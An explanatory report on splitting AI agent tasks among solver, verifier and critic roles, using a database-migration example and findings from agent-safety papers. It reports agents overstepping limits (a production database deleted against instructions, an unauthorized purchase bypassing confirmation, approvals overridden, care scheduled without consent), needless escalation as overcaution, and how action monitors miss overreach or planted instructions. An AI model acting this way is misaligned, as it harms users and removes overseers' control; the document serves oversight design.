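# Solver, Verifier and Critic: Dividing AI Task Execution Among Three Models and Calibrating the Risk Estimates

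## What the solver, the verifier and the critic each do

An AI system can divide a task among three roles. A solver proposes an answer, a plan or an action. A verifier compares the proposal with stated constraints and accepts or rejects it. A critic estimates the probability that the proposal will fail or cause harm. The division matters most for agents, which are language models that can use software tools to edit files, change databases or spend money, because their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads their output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorized purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation.

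The solver, verifier and critic are defined by what they output, so one language model can fill all three roles under three different prompts. A verifier can also be something other than a model, such as a test suite that passes or fails a piece of code. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines models with a program. Six language-model roles suggest what to claim, check and run, but a deterministic program computes every verdict.

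Suppose an agent maintains a company's database and proposes 1,000 changes over several months: new indexes, corrected records, altered columns and tables moved to a new layout. Of these, 100 are unsafe, meaning that an engineer who knew all the facts would not let them run as they stand, because they would lose data, interrupt service or go ahead without a required approval. These invented numbers illustrate what each role can and cannot do.

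### Why a verdict is not a probability

A constraint is a rule that somebody thought of in advance. The company might require every table migration to have the owner's approval, a tested way to undo it and a slot in the maintenance window. A migration can meet all these requirements and still lock a busy table for an hour, because traffic has tripled since the company wrote the rules and none of them covers traffic. Conversely, a change that corrects a typo in a column's description but lacks the required ticket number breaks a rule without doing any harm.

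Rabanser and colleagues measure rule-breaking and harm separately. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent violates no constraint, whether or not any harm is visible. Severity is an average over the violating tasks only, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, always with low severity, scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that breaks a rule in only 2.5% of tasks, always with high severity, also scores 0.975. Counting verdicts alone would rank the second agent higher, though some people might consider it the more dangerous one. The formula counts severity only where the agent violated a constraint, so a database migration that obeys every rule but locks a busy table adds nothing to the measured risk, and a system needs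 a critic to catch it.

A critic cannot replace the verifier either. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" when the agent gets the right result by a forbidden procedure. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act for patients, has many such runs, including some in which the agent scheduled care without the patient's permission. In seven of its hard scenarios, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs, none of which earned a strict pass. A critic that estimated only the chance of missing the outcome would have been right to give those runs a low risk, even when the patient had not consented.

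Separating the two questions is easier than combining the answers. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight models on 600 scenarios drawn from accident investigations and emergency-management records. Each scenario's request had four wordings, one neutral and three that added pressure from urgency, authority or social conformity. The models had to choose whether to cooperate, refuse or escalate to a higher authority. In one set-up, separate specialists judged whether the request broke a rule, whether complying could do hidden harm and whether the decision needed oversight, and a final responder combined their views. This set-up was 55.5% accurate, against 59.1% for a single agent that decided directly. Needless escalation, measured on the cases that called for cooperation or refusal, rose from 3.79% with the single agent to 28.27% with the specialists. Some of that rise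 came from asking the questions at all, since needless escalation averaged about 16% when one specialist had to answer all of them. However, all the specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, and none gave a probability. The models were also old by late 2026 standards, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result is more a reason to take care over how a system combines its checks than a reason to ask one vague question.

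### One migration, four outcomes

In one of the 1,000 changes, the agent plans to move the table of customer orders to a new layout. The plan is to create the new table, copy the rows, switch the application over and drop the old table. Under the company's rules, the table's owner must approve the exact script, and an approval lapses after seven days.

The solver outputs the script, a procedure for undoing it, and a reference to the approval. The solver has very likely read the rule about approvals, but that is weak protection against breaking it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed 12 open models in realistic work environments where finishing the user's request meant overriding an authority the user did not hold, such as an approver's sign-off. Almost all the violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result, and in most of the judged runs the agent had written the rule down before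 acting. So the company has good reason to have something other than the solver check the approval.

The verifier looks up the approval and checks the approver's name, the script version and the date against the rules. A short program can do this. The critic estimates the probability of data loss or an outage within, say, a day of the change, based on the script, the size of the table, the current traffic and the record of similar migrations. Suppose the company lets changes run unattended only when that probability is below 5%. Four things can then happen.

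- **Execute.** The approval is current, the other constraints hold and the critic's estimate is 1%. The migration runs.
- **Revise.** The owner approved version 3 of the script and the solver has since edited it. The verifier rejects the proposal, and the solver either restores version 3 or asks the owner to approve version 4. The new proposal goes through both checks again.
- **Refuse.** The owner has turned the migration down, or a legal hold forbids dropping the old table. No rewording of the proposal would help, and the system stops.
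- **Defer.** Every constraint holds, but the critic's estimate is 20%. The system hands the decision to a database administrator.

A harder case is a migration with an estimated 1% risk of an outage, whose approval lapsed an hour ago. The low risk does not excuse the breach, because the approval rule exists partly to give the owner a say. If the company wants a grace period, it can write one into the constraints, and the verifier will apply it consistently.

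### Counting a verifier's errors

The base rate is the share of all proposals that are bad before any check. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of the unsafe changes and 95% of the safe ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Safe changes | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| All changes | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

The false-accept rate is the share of bad proposals that the check lets through, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false-reject rate is the share of good proposals that it turns down, here 45 of 900, or 5%. But the company's engineers will care most about the share of passed proposals that are unsafe, which is 30 of the 885 that pass, or 3.4%.

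It is easy to confuse the 30% with the 3.4%, since both describe unsafe changes that the verifier accepted. The denominators differ. In general, with base rate b, false-accept rate a and false-reject rate r,

share of accepted proposals that are bad = b·a / (b·a + (1 − b)(1 − r)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855) = 0.034. The result depends heavily on the solver. With the same verifier, 24% of accepted changes are unsafe if half of the solver's changes are unsafe, but the figure falls to about 0.3% if only 1% of them are. (This assumes that the verifier's error rates don't change with the solver. They may, because the few mistakes a good solver still makes could be the hardest to spot.) To work out how safe the accepted changes will be, a builder therefore needs both the published false-accept rate and the base rate, which is the share of the solver's changes that are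 unsafe.

Of the 115 changes the verifier rejects, 45 were fine, so an engineer who reviews the rejections will find that about two in five were unnecessary. Sometimes the verifier rejects a good change because a rule is too literal. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based check that fails to recognize "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. False accepts can happen because the verifier misapplies a rule or because no rule covers the harm. A better verifier only helps with misapplied rules.

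The 885 accepted changes also all have the same verdict, so on that information alone each has a 3.4% chance of being unsafe. A useful critic would give them different risk estimates, perhaps 0.2% for a routine index and perhaps 20% for the migration of the orders table, so that the administrator can spend time on the changes that need it.

### Where the roles come from

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the solver and the verifier as a generator and a test in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). In their account, stating a problem means specifying a generator of possible solutions and a test for them, and solving it means generating something that passes the test. For the equation AX + B = CX + D, the test is to substitute a number for X and check whether the two sides are equal. A generator could try numbers at random, but one that rearranges the equation gets to the answer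 directly because it has part of the test built into it.

Their chess example also contains something like a critic. A program can test for checkmate exactly, but no known generator produces only winning moves. The program therefore also uses "approximate, and often erroneous, measures" of how likely each line of play is to lead to a win, and chooses its moves based on them.

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes an actor that chooses actions and a critic whose output is usually a number scoring the actor's last action. The learning rule goes back to a pole-balancing system that Barto, Sutton and Anderson published in 1983. The critic learns to predict a weighted sum of future rewards,

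V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward one step ahead, r₂ the reward two steps ahead and so on, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is not a probability, but it can come very close to one. Let the signal be 1 at the moment the database fails, let the episode end there, and let the signal be 0 at every other step. With γ near 1, the expected value of the sum is then roughly the probability of failure. The main difference lies in what the number is for. Barto's critic trains the actor over many attempts, while the critic of a three-role system informs a decision about one proposal.

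The rule that whoever prepares a transaction should not also approve it comes from finance, where it is called maker–checker or the four-eyes principle. The core principles for banking supervision published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) list segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under this principle. They also require control staff to have enough expertise and authority to be an effective check. Microsoft's *AI agent design patterns* uses the name maker–checker for a loop in which a maker agent proposes something, a checker agent critiques it, and the maker tries again. This can be a weaker check than a bank's, because a bank's checker can stop a payment by withholding a required signature, whereas a critique blocks nothing unless the surrounding program treats it as a verdict.

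### What papers mean by "verifier" and "critic"

The roles have mixed origins, so the terms vary between papers. The verifier agent in *Dr. MAS* (2026) must end its review of the solver's work with "approve" or "reject", and this report uses "verifier" in the same sense. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) has a component that gives the same two verdicts but calls it the Critic. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) also has a Critic agent, for the machining of titanium rotor blades. It checks recommendations for coherence, physical plausibility, safety bounds and documented sources, then passes them on, sends them back or escalates to a person, so it is a verifier that also makes some of the later decisions. *LM Agents May Fail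 to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) uses both words for one component, a "risk verifier" that works as an "independent critic" and reviews actions before they run.

Other critics mainly give written feedback. The one in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) inspects the live application without changing it, writes a critique in plain prose and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the verdict is "incorrect", it adds code for a better next step. It therefore does the work of both a verifier and a solver, but it doesn't state a probability. Barto's critic, by contrast, scores an action without indicating what the actor should have done instead.

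Verifiers often return scores. Venktesh and colleagues sort them by method. Discriminative verifiers give a numerical score, generative ones write critiques or judgments, and symbolic ones check with formal logic. Some verifiers combine these methods. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trains a verifier that writes several critiques of each solution and merges them into one score. The system uses this score to weight votes or to decide whether to abstain from answering.

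A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rate an agent's work on a 20-level scale, then averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of keeping only the most likely rating. If the model puts half its weight on 14 and half on 16, the score is 15. The finer scores help in comparing candidates, which ordinary ratings had tied 27% of the time on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. A score of 15 out of 20 does not mean a 75% chance that the work is correct. With a cut-off, say at 12, the score yields a verdict and the component is a verifier. To use it as a critic, a builder would have to turn the score into a probability of failure and then show that the probability is calibrated, so that about one in five of the proposals given a 20% risk go wrong.

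## Dividing the work among the three roles

In a three-role system, which role handles a requirement depends on what it takes to tell whether a proposal meets it. Sometimes a lookup is enough, sometimes someone has to read a document, and sometimes it is only possible to estimate.

### A procedure for assigning requirements

The first step is to write each requirement as a sentence that is either true or false of a given proposal, such as "the table's owner approved this exact script within the last seven days". The next step is to ask these questions in order, stopping at the first yes.

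1. Can a program settle it by looking up records and doing arithmetic? Then write the program.
2. Do the available documents settle it for a careful reader? Then give the rule and the documents to a verifier model.
3. Does it depend on what will happen, or on a danger that no rule mentions? Then leave it to the critic.

Programs and verifier models both fill the verifier's role, since both return verdicts. A requirement that seems to need two verdicts usually contains two requirements. For example, the company wants a tested way to undo the migration. A program can confirm from a log that the undo script restored a copy of the database, but checking whether the script would also keep the orders that customers place between the switch and the undo requires reading the script.

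For the migration of the orders table, the assignment might look like this:

| Requirement | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approved this exact script within seven days | Program | Approval register, script version, date |
| The migration starts inside the maintenance window | Program | Calendar |
| The undo script passed a test on a copy | Program | Test log |
| The undo script keeps orders placed after the switch | Verifier model | Both scripts |
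| The script does what the approval request described | Verifier model | Request and script |
| The owner's comments contain no unmet condition | Verifier model | Comments in the register |
| No legal hold covers the old table | Program if the register lists tables, verifier model if holds are letters | Register or letters |
| The migration finishes before the window closes | Critic | Table size, past durations |
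| Nothing else causes an outage or loses data | Critic | Script, traffic, past incidents |

It makes sense to run the programs first because they use almost no compute, and the models then only have to look at proposals that pass. Requirements can also move up the table over time. If the critic keeps giving high risk estimates to migrations that lock busy tables, and the engineers keep agreeing, the company can write a rule about locks and traffic for a program to apply. The database itself can enforce some of these rules when it writes data.

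Programs can take over some of the work. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service. Programs could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. One airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because nothing outside the model enforced the rule against it. Adding the programs removed a large class of violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that when an action is blocked, the agent tries something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

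The 74% comes from benchmarks with unusually clear rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. Many gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". A company with equally vague rules will have few that a program can apply until it writes clearer ones.

Programs also apply bad rules exactly as written. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that its own coded policy can still produce a wrong decision if a rule is wrong, an exception is missing or a fact is incomplete. It recommends testing the rules themselves, for instance with scenarios that someone else wrote and with small deliberate changes to the rules that should make the tests fail. The database company could keep old migrations with known faults and run them through the checks whenever someone edits a rule.

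### The argument for a checker outside the solver

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made an early case for external checkers in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models are good at suggesting plans but can neither plan reliably nor verify plans. In their framework, a model proposes a plan and a set of "critics" checks it. Hard critics check correctness, including timing, resources and whether each step is possible at the point where it occurs. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge things like style and the user's preferences. The system returns a plan only if it passes every hard critic, so the hard critics are verifiers in the sense used here.

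Only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 produced on its own would run without errors and reach the goal. When VAL, an existing program for validating plans, reported errors back to GPT-4, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds on a block-stacking task and to 70% on a logistics task. Even with this feedback, the success rate reached only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, because the model then rarely suggested a plausible plan. A checker can reject bad plans, but the solver still has to produce good ones. In a separate test on coloring graphs, the results got worse when GPT-4 criticized its own solutions, because it failed to recognize correct colorings it had found.

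Contrary to earlier claims, language models can plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created planning tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. External checkers are still useful when the solver is this good. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, and a checker can catch a faulty plan before anyone carries it out. A sound checker accepts only plans that are correct according to its description of the world, regardless of how good the solver is. Its weakness is that the description may leave out something that matters, such as traffic.

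In *VerAct*, Nguyen tested the same division on agents that had to respect limits on medication, spending and the order of operations. A language model proposed each action, and a symbolic layer, which is a program that applies explicit rules, checked it. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. An action that breaks a coded rule cannot run, so the absence of violations is not very surprising. The success rate is more informative, because a system could also avoid violations by refusing every action.

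Using language models as the checkers cut performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the problems to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. A program avoids both kinds of mistake when it calculates whether an approval is more than seven days old. However, guardrails that relied on code generation had a success rate of only 15.4%, so writing a check as code does not guarantee that it works well.

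These results leave open whether the gain comes from having several components or from the coded checks. *Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026) tried to separate the two using engineering problems whose constraints contradict one another, so that the right response is to report the contradiction. On a chemical reactor design with seven constraints, a single model with coded checks succeeded in 95% of runs, and the full multi-agent system succeeded in 100%. Without the coded checks, groups of models that debated or checked one another in sequence found no contradictions in 80 trials.

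Zhang's tests were small, with 20 or 30 runs per condition, and used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models. GPT-4o never found the contradiction on its own, but on one task it did so 90% of the time when the prompt told it to look for one. So the coded checks helped partly by making sure that the system looked for contradictions every time.

A pilot in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) also suggests this. It put programmed checks before model-based ones in a question-answering agent and recorded which check led to each correction. Programmed checks led to eight of the nine corrections. The pilot covered only 47 runs on five questions with one small model, so the proportion could easily differ elsewhere, but the programmed checks cost nothing to run, unlike the model-based ones.

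### What a separate look by the same model adds

A program can't check every requirement, because some have to be checked by reading. Using the solver's own model as the verifier is an obvious way to save resources, but it isn't clear that this helps, because the verifier then has no information about risk that the solver lacks.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* gives a reason it might. The researchers collected 328 simulated runs in which agents had taken risky actions, and gave each model three tests. In the knowledge test, they described the situation in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. In the identification test, they showed the model the full record of the run and asked the same question. In the execution test, they cut the record off before the risky action and let the model continue as the agent.

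All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. On average, they recognized the risk in the full record in 78.2% of cases but acted safely in only 13.3%. These percentages are not quite comparable, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The 13.3% also doesn't show how often agents act safely in ordinary work, because the researchers picked situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Still, the gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it suggests that a model can do better when its only job is to judge the action.

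The researchers then had a second copy of the same model review each action before it ran. A further step, the abstractor, first rewrote the details of the run as a general description, to bring the review closer to the knowledge test. Here are the shares of cases in which the agent acted safely, for four of the eight models they tried:

| Model | No safeguard | Safety instructions in the prompt | Separate verifier with abstractor |
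|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Averaged over all eight models, the rate was 14% for the unguarded agent, 45% with better instructions alone and 69% with the verifier. The paper's headline improvement of 55.3% is the difference in percentage points between the first and last of these. Better instructions account for 31 of those points, so the remaining 24 are a fairer measure of what the verifier adds. That is still a lot, but for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, the verifier added only 9 points.

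The study included no harmless cases, so it could not measure the false-reject rate. Helpfulness scores were about the same as those of the agent with safety instructions, which is mildly reassuring, but a company would want to test such a verifier on several hundred routine changes before relying on it.

### What each role should see

A verifier that reads everything the solver wrote may accept the solver's reasons along with its action. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model decides whether each potentially harmful action may run, so that the user doesn't have to approve it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The explanations might contain a persuasive but wrong claim that the user had agreed, and the tool output might contain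 instructions that an attacker had planted.

Anthropic also tried other combinations. Adding the explanations and tool output made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The checker caught the most when it saw only the actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' normal work. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes. Because that sample is so small, the true share let through could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

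In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the history of a shared code repository. This is a good reason to keep approvals in a register. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes attempts to run migrations on a production database. With a register, a program can look up whether the owner has approved version 4 of a migration script, which is much easier than having a model infer it from a conversation.

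Without enough information, a checker can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. So the checker should be given the facts but not the solver's account of them. For the migration, the verifier should read the script, the rule and the owner's comments, which a program fetches directly from the register. It doesn't need the solver's argument that version 4 is essentially what the owner approved. The critic needs a wider view, including current traffic and the record of similar migrations. This information should also come straight from the source, because a summary by the solver could omit an important figure.

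Afoud and Wu propose similar limits for every role. Their verifier models would read the work and the specification it must meet, but never the transcript. The solver would get its objective, the rules and a record of its own rejected attempts. They have not yet built or tested this part of the design.

### Who has the final word

Suppose a system scores a migration from 0 to 1 on five checks, including the owner's approval, and runs it if the average is at least 0.75. A migration that scores 1 on the other four checks and 0 on approval averages 0.8, so it runs. Averaging makes sense when a high score on one check can make up for a low score on another, but high scores on the other checks can't make up for missing approval.

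Hoang and colleagues avoid the problem in their system for machining rotor blades. The system's Critic agent, which works mainly as a verifier, limits how far a recommendation can shift the cutting tool. It also traces every number to the calculation that produced it and every machining rule to an entry in a database of technical literature. The Critic can compute an overall quality score between 0 and 1, but a high score cannot override a failed check. Similarly, *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, gives no overall ranking to advice with a hard failure at any of its gates, however strong the advice is elsewhere.

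When a check fails, the Critic has a fixed number of attempts to get the work corrected. Once those attempts run out, it must escalate to a person. This prevents a recommendation from being approved just because it was resubmitted repeatedly. The person receives the recommendation, the list of failed checks and the minimum further information needed to settle the matter. People can overrule the Critic, and the system records any override.

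To measure what the Critic contributes, Hoang and colleagues removed 30% of the hints about which tools a query required, then ran 75 queries on each of six models with and without the Critic. They scored the choice of tools with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.67 with the Critic. This is strong evidence that a checker can repair incomplete work when it is given a standard for complete work, but much weaker evidence about safety, since the researchers did not count how often the Critic accepted a harmful recommendation.

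For the database company, a short program can make the final decision. It blocks the migration after any rejection and otherwise compares the critic's estimate with the company's limit. Afoud and Wu's definition of verification also makes rejections binding. The verifier model will sometimes be wrong, so an administrator needs a way to overrule it, with a record of who did so and why. Claude Code similarly goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

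### Would one model do as well with the same compute?

Adding roles requires more model calls and takes more time. A three-role system may look better than a single model only because it has done more computation, so for a fair comparison the single model should get the same amount of computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one model with five multi-agent designs on questions that require linking several facts. Each system had the same total budget of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning. In one design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic worked in parallel. In another, two models debated. The single model came first or tied statistically for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, its average accuracy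 was 39.0%, against 38.0% for debate and 36.5% for the design with a skeptic.

They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that agents pass to one another. If the agents compute M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as any reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela expect several agents to catch up when the context is long or noisy enough for a single model to use it badly.

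In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reached a similar conclusion from nine published studies. The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that sampled one model repeatedly or matched the multi-agent system's budget. The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. In results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi takes from Choi and colleagues (2025), a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a simple majority vote over the five agents' first answers.

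This evidence counts against a verifier that has only the solver's text to work from, but not against one that looks up the approval or runs the migration on a copy of the database, because those results were never part of C. It also does not settle the case of the risk verifier built on the solver's own model, because there the solver had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, a kind of imperfection the theory does not cover. But the single agent in that study did not get the verifier's extra computation, so some of the 24 points might come from that computation rather than from having a separate verifier. A company can check this by running the comparison on its own tasks, with the single model reviewing its own plan before it acts.

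### When everybody reviews and nobody checks

Adding reviewers can also divide responsibility so much that nobody looks at the work as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

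The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. Capability did not predict the gap in general, though. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

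Srinivasan and colleagues then tried having a dedicated reviewer, other coders or the manager review each coder's work, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file, worked better, though results varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out, before dividing up the work, what the whole system had to achieve. Even then, Opus 4.6 was still 8 points behind the single agent on the recommender.

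The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because they were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had seen it. In a regression on the sepsis results, the single agent's 24-point advantage over the team shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The safety document seems to have made the agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it hardly changed how often they tested the program. The regression doesn't prove that the three behaviors caused the gap, the association was weaker on the recommender, and all the models came from Anthropic.

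These teams split up the work of building a program, whereas a solver, a verifier and a critic all work on the same proposal, so a three-role system may well have smaller gaps. Gaps can still occur, though. The verifier can confirm that the migration follows the rules, and the critic can estimate the chance of an outage, without either of them testing the ordering application on the new table. The company can guard against this by writing down what counts as a successful migration before the solver starts, and by making one named administrator or agent responsible for rehearsing the whole change on a copy, with the authority to stop the change.

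## Choosing among candidate solutions with a verifier

A solver can write several candidate solutions to the same task, such as five scripts for migrating the orders table, and the verifier can help pick one. In best-of-N selection, the system samples N candidates and keeps the one that the verifier ranks highest. The candidates differ because language models generate text partly at random.

Best-of-N selection only works if producing a candidate does no harm. The company can write five scripts, but it can run only one of them on the real database, so it has to compare them by reading them or by trying them on copies. Best-of-N selection also picks a winner even when all five scripts are unsafe, so the winner still has to satisfy the constraints and get a risk estimate from the critic.

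### Scoring the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early example for language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and trained a version of GPT-3 on most of them. This solver then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned from these marks to predict the probability that a solution was right. On new problems, the solver again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest predicted probability.

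With enough training data, adding the verifier helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues inferred from this that the verifier often relied on fairly crude cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400, then started to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores above all the others, and best-of-N selection will pick it.

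This type of scorer is called an outcome reward model because its training labels depend only on each solution's final result. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. If the database company trained such a model on past migrations, the model would learn to approve scripts that worked only because no customer placed an order during the switch.

### Scoring each step

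The alternative is a process reward model, which scores every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the individual steps of solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a much harder set of problems, and trained a model based on GPT-4 to predict whether each step was correct. The score of a whole solution was the product of its step probabilities. A solution with three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.51, and the 0.6 also shows where to look for the mistake. (Whether such a product is a calibrated probability is a separate question.)

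Choosing solutions with this scorer gave correct answers to 78.2% of 500 test problems. The researchers also tested it on recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 candidates per question. Step scoring got 72.9% right, outcome scoring 63.8%, and a majority vote over the candidates' answers 61.3%. The outcome scorer beat the vote only on the competition problems. On the calculus exam, it got 68.9% right, compared with 80.0% for the vote.

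The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two scorers were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which their large step scorer labeled in place of humans. Training on step labels still gave better results. In the same set-up, choosing mostly convincing wrong solutions to label made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

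### Where step scoring stopped winning

Hand-labeling on this scale is no longer necessary. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes later work that generated the step labels automatically or with formal verification tools. For agents, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate its value from how runs that include it tend to end. The paper itself proposes replacing the learned step scorer with programmed checks derived from the input and output types that each operation declares.

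The advantage of step scoring is also narrower than it first appeared. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four scorers trained under the same conditions. Two scored outcomes and two scored steps, and in each pair one gave a number directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first. In mathematics, step scoring generally beat outcome scoring among the scorers that gave a number directly, as in the earlier work. Across 14 subjects, it was no better than outcome scoring. The most reliable scorer overall wrote out its reasoning and then judged the whole solution.

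One reason is that errors add up over long solutions. If a step scorer wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 55% of correct forty-step solutions. Long solutions also tend to include mistakes that the solver later fixes, and a scorer that stops at the first mistake cannot credit the fix. An agent that starts a migration script badly and then rewrites it would be penalized in the same way. Finally, another language model produced the step labels outside mathematics, and some of them were wrong.

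Giving the verifier tools helps more than scoring either outcomes or steps. In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one verifier agent follows a solution from its premises to its conclusion, another works back from the conclusion, and both can run Python code. The researchers trained a small model to do both jobs. On 500 MATH problems with 128 candidates each, the best outcome scorer got 55.4% right, the best step scorer 70.2% and the tool-using verifier 79.0%. On the easier school problems from 2021, however, the best step scorer stayed slightly ahead, at 95.4% against 93.3%. One of the weaker step scorers fell from 66.0% to 57.5% on those problems when the number of candidates rose from 32 to 128. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline beyond 400 candidates.

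### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time. Five samples are all wrong with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so 92% of the time they contain at least one right answer, which a perfect verifier would find.

Now suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that it accepts. Of 100 samples, 40 are right and the verifier accepts 36 of them. The other 60 are wrong and it accepts 18. So 36 of the 54 accepted answers, or 67%, are right. Drawing more samples doesn't change this figure, because every sample faces the same check:

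| Samples allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| 5 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The extra samples produce answers in cases that had none before, but a third of these new answers are wrong. This is worthwhile for a quiz, but it may well not be for a database migration, because a system that finds no acceptable script can still ask an administrator.

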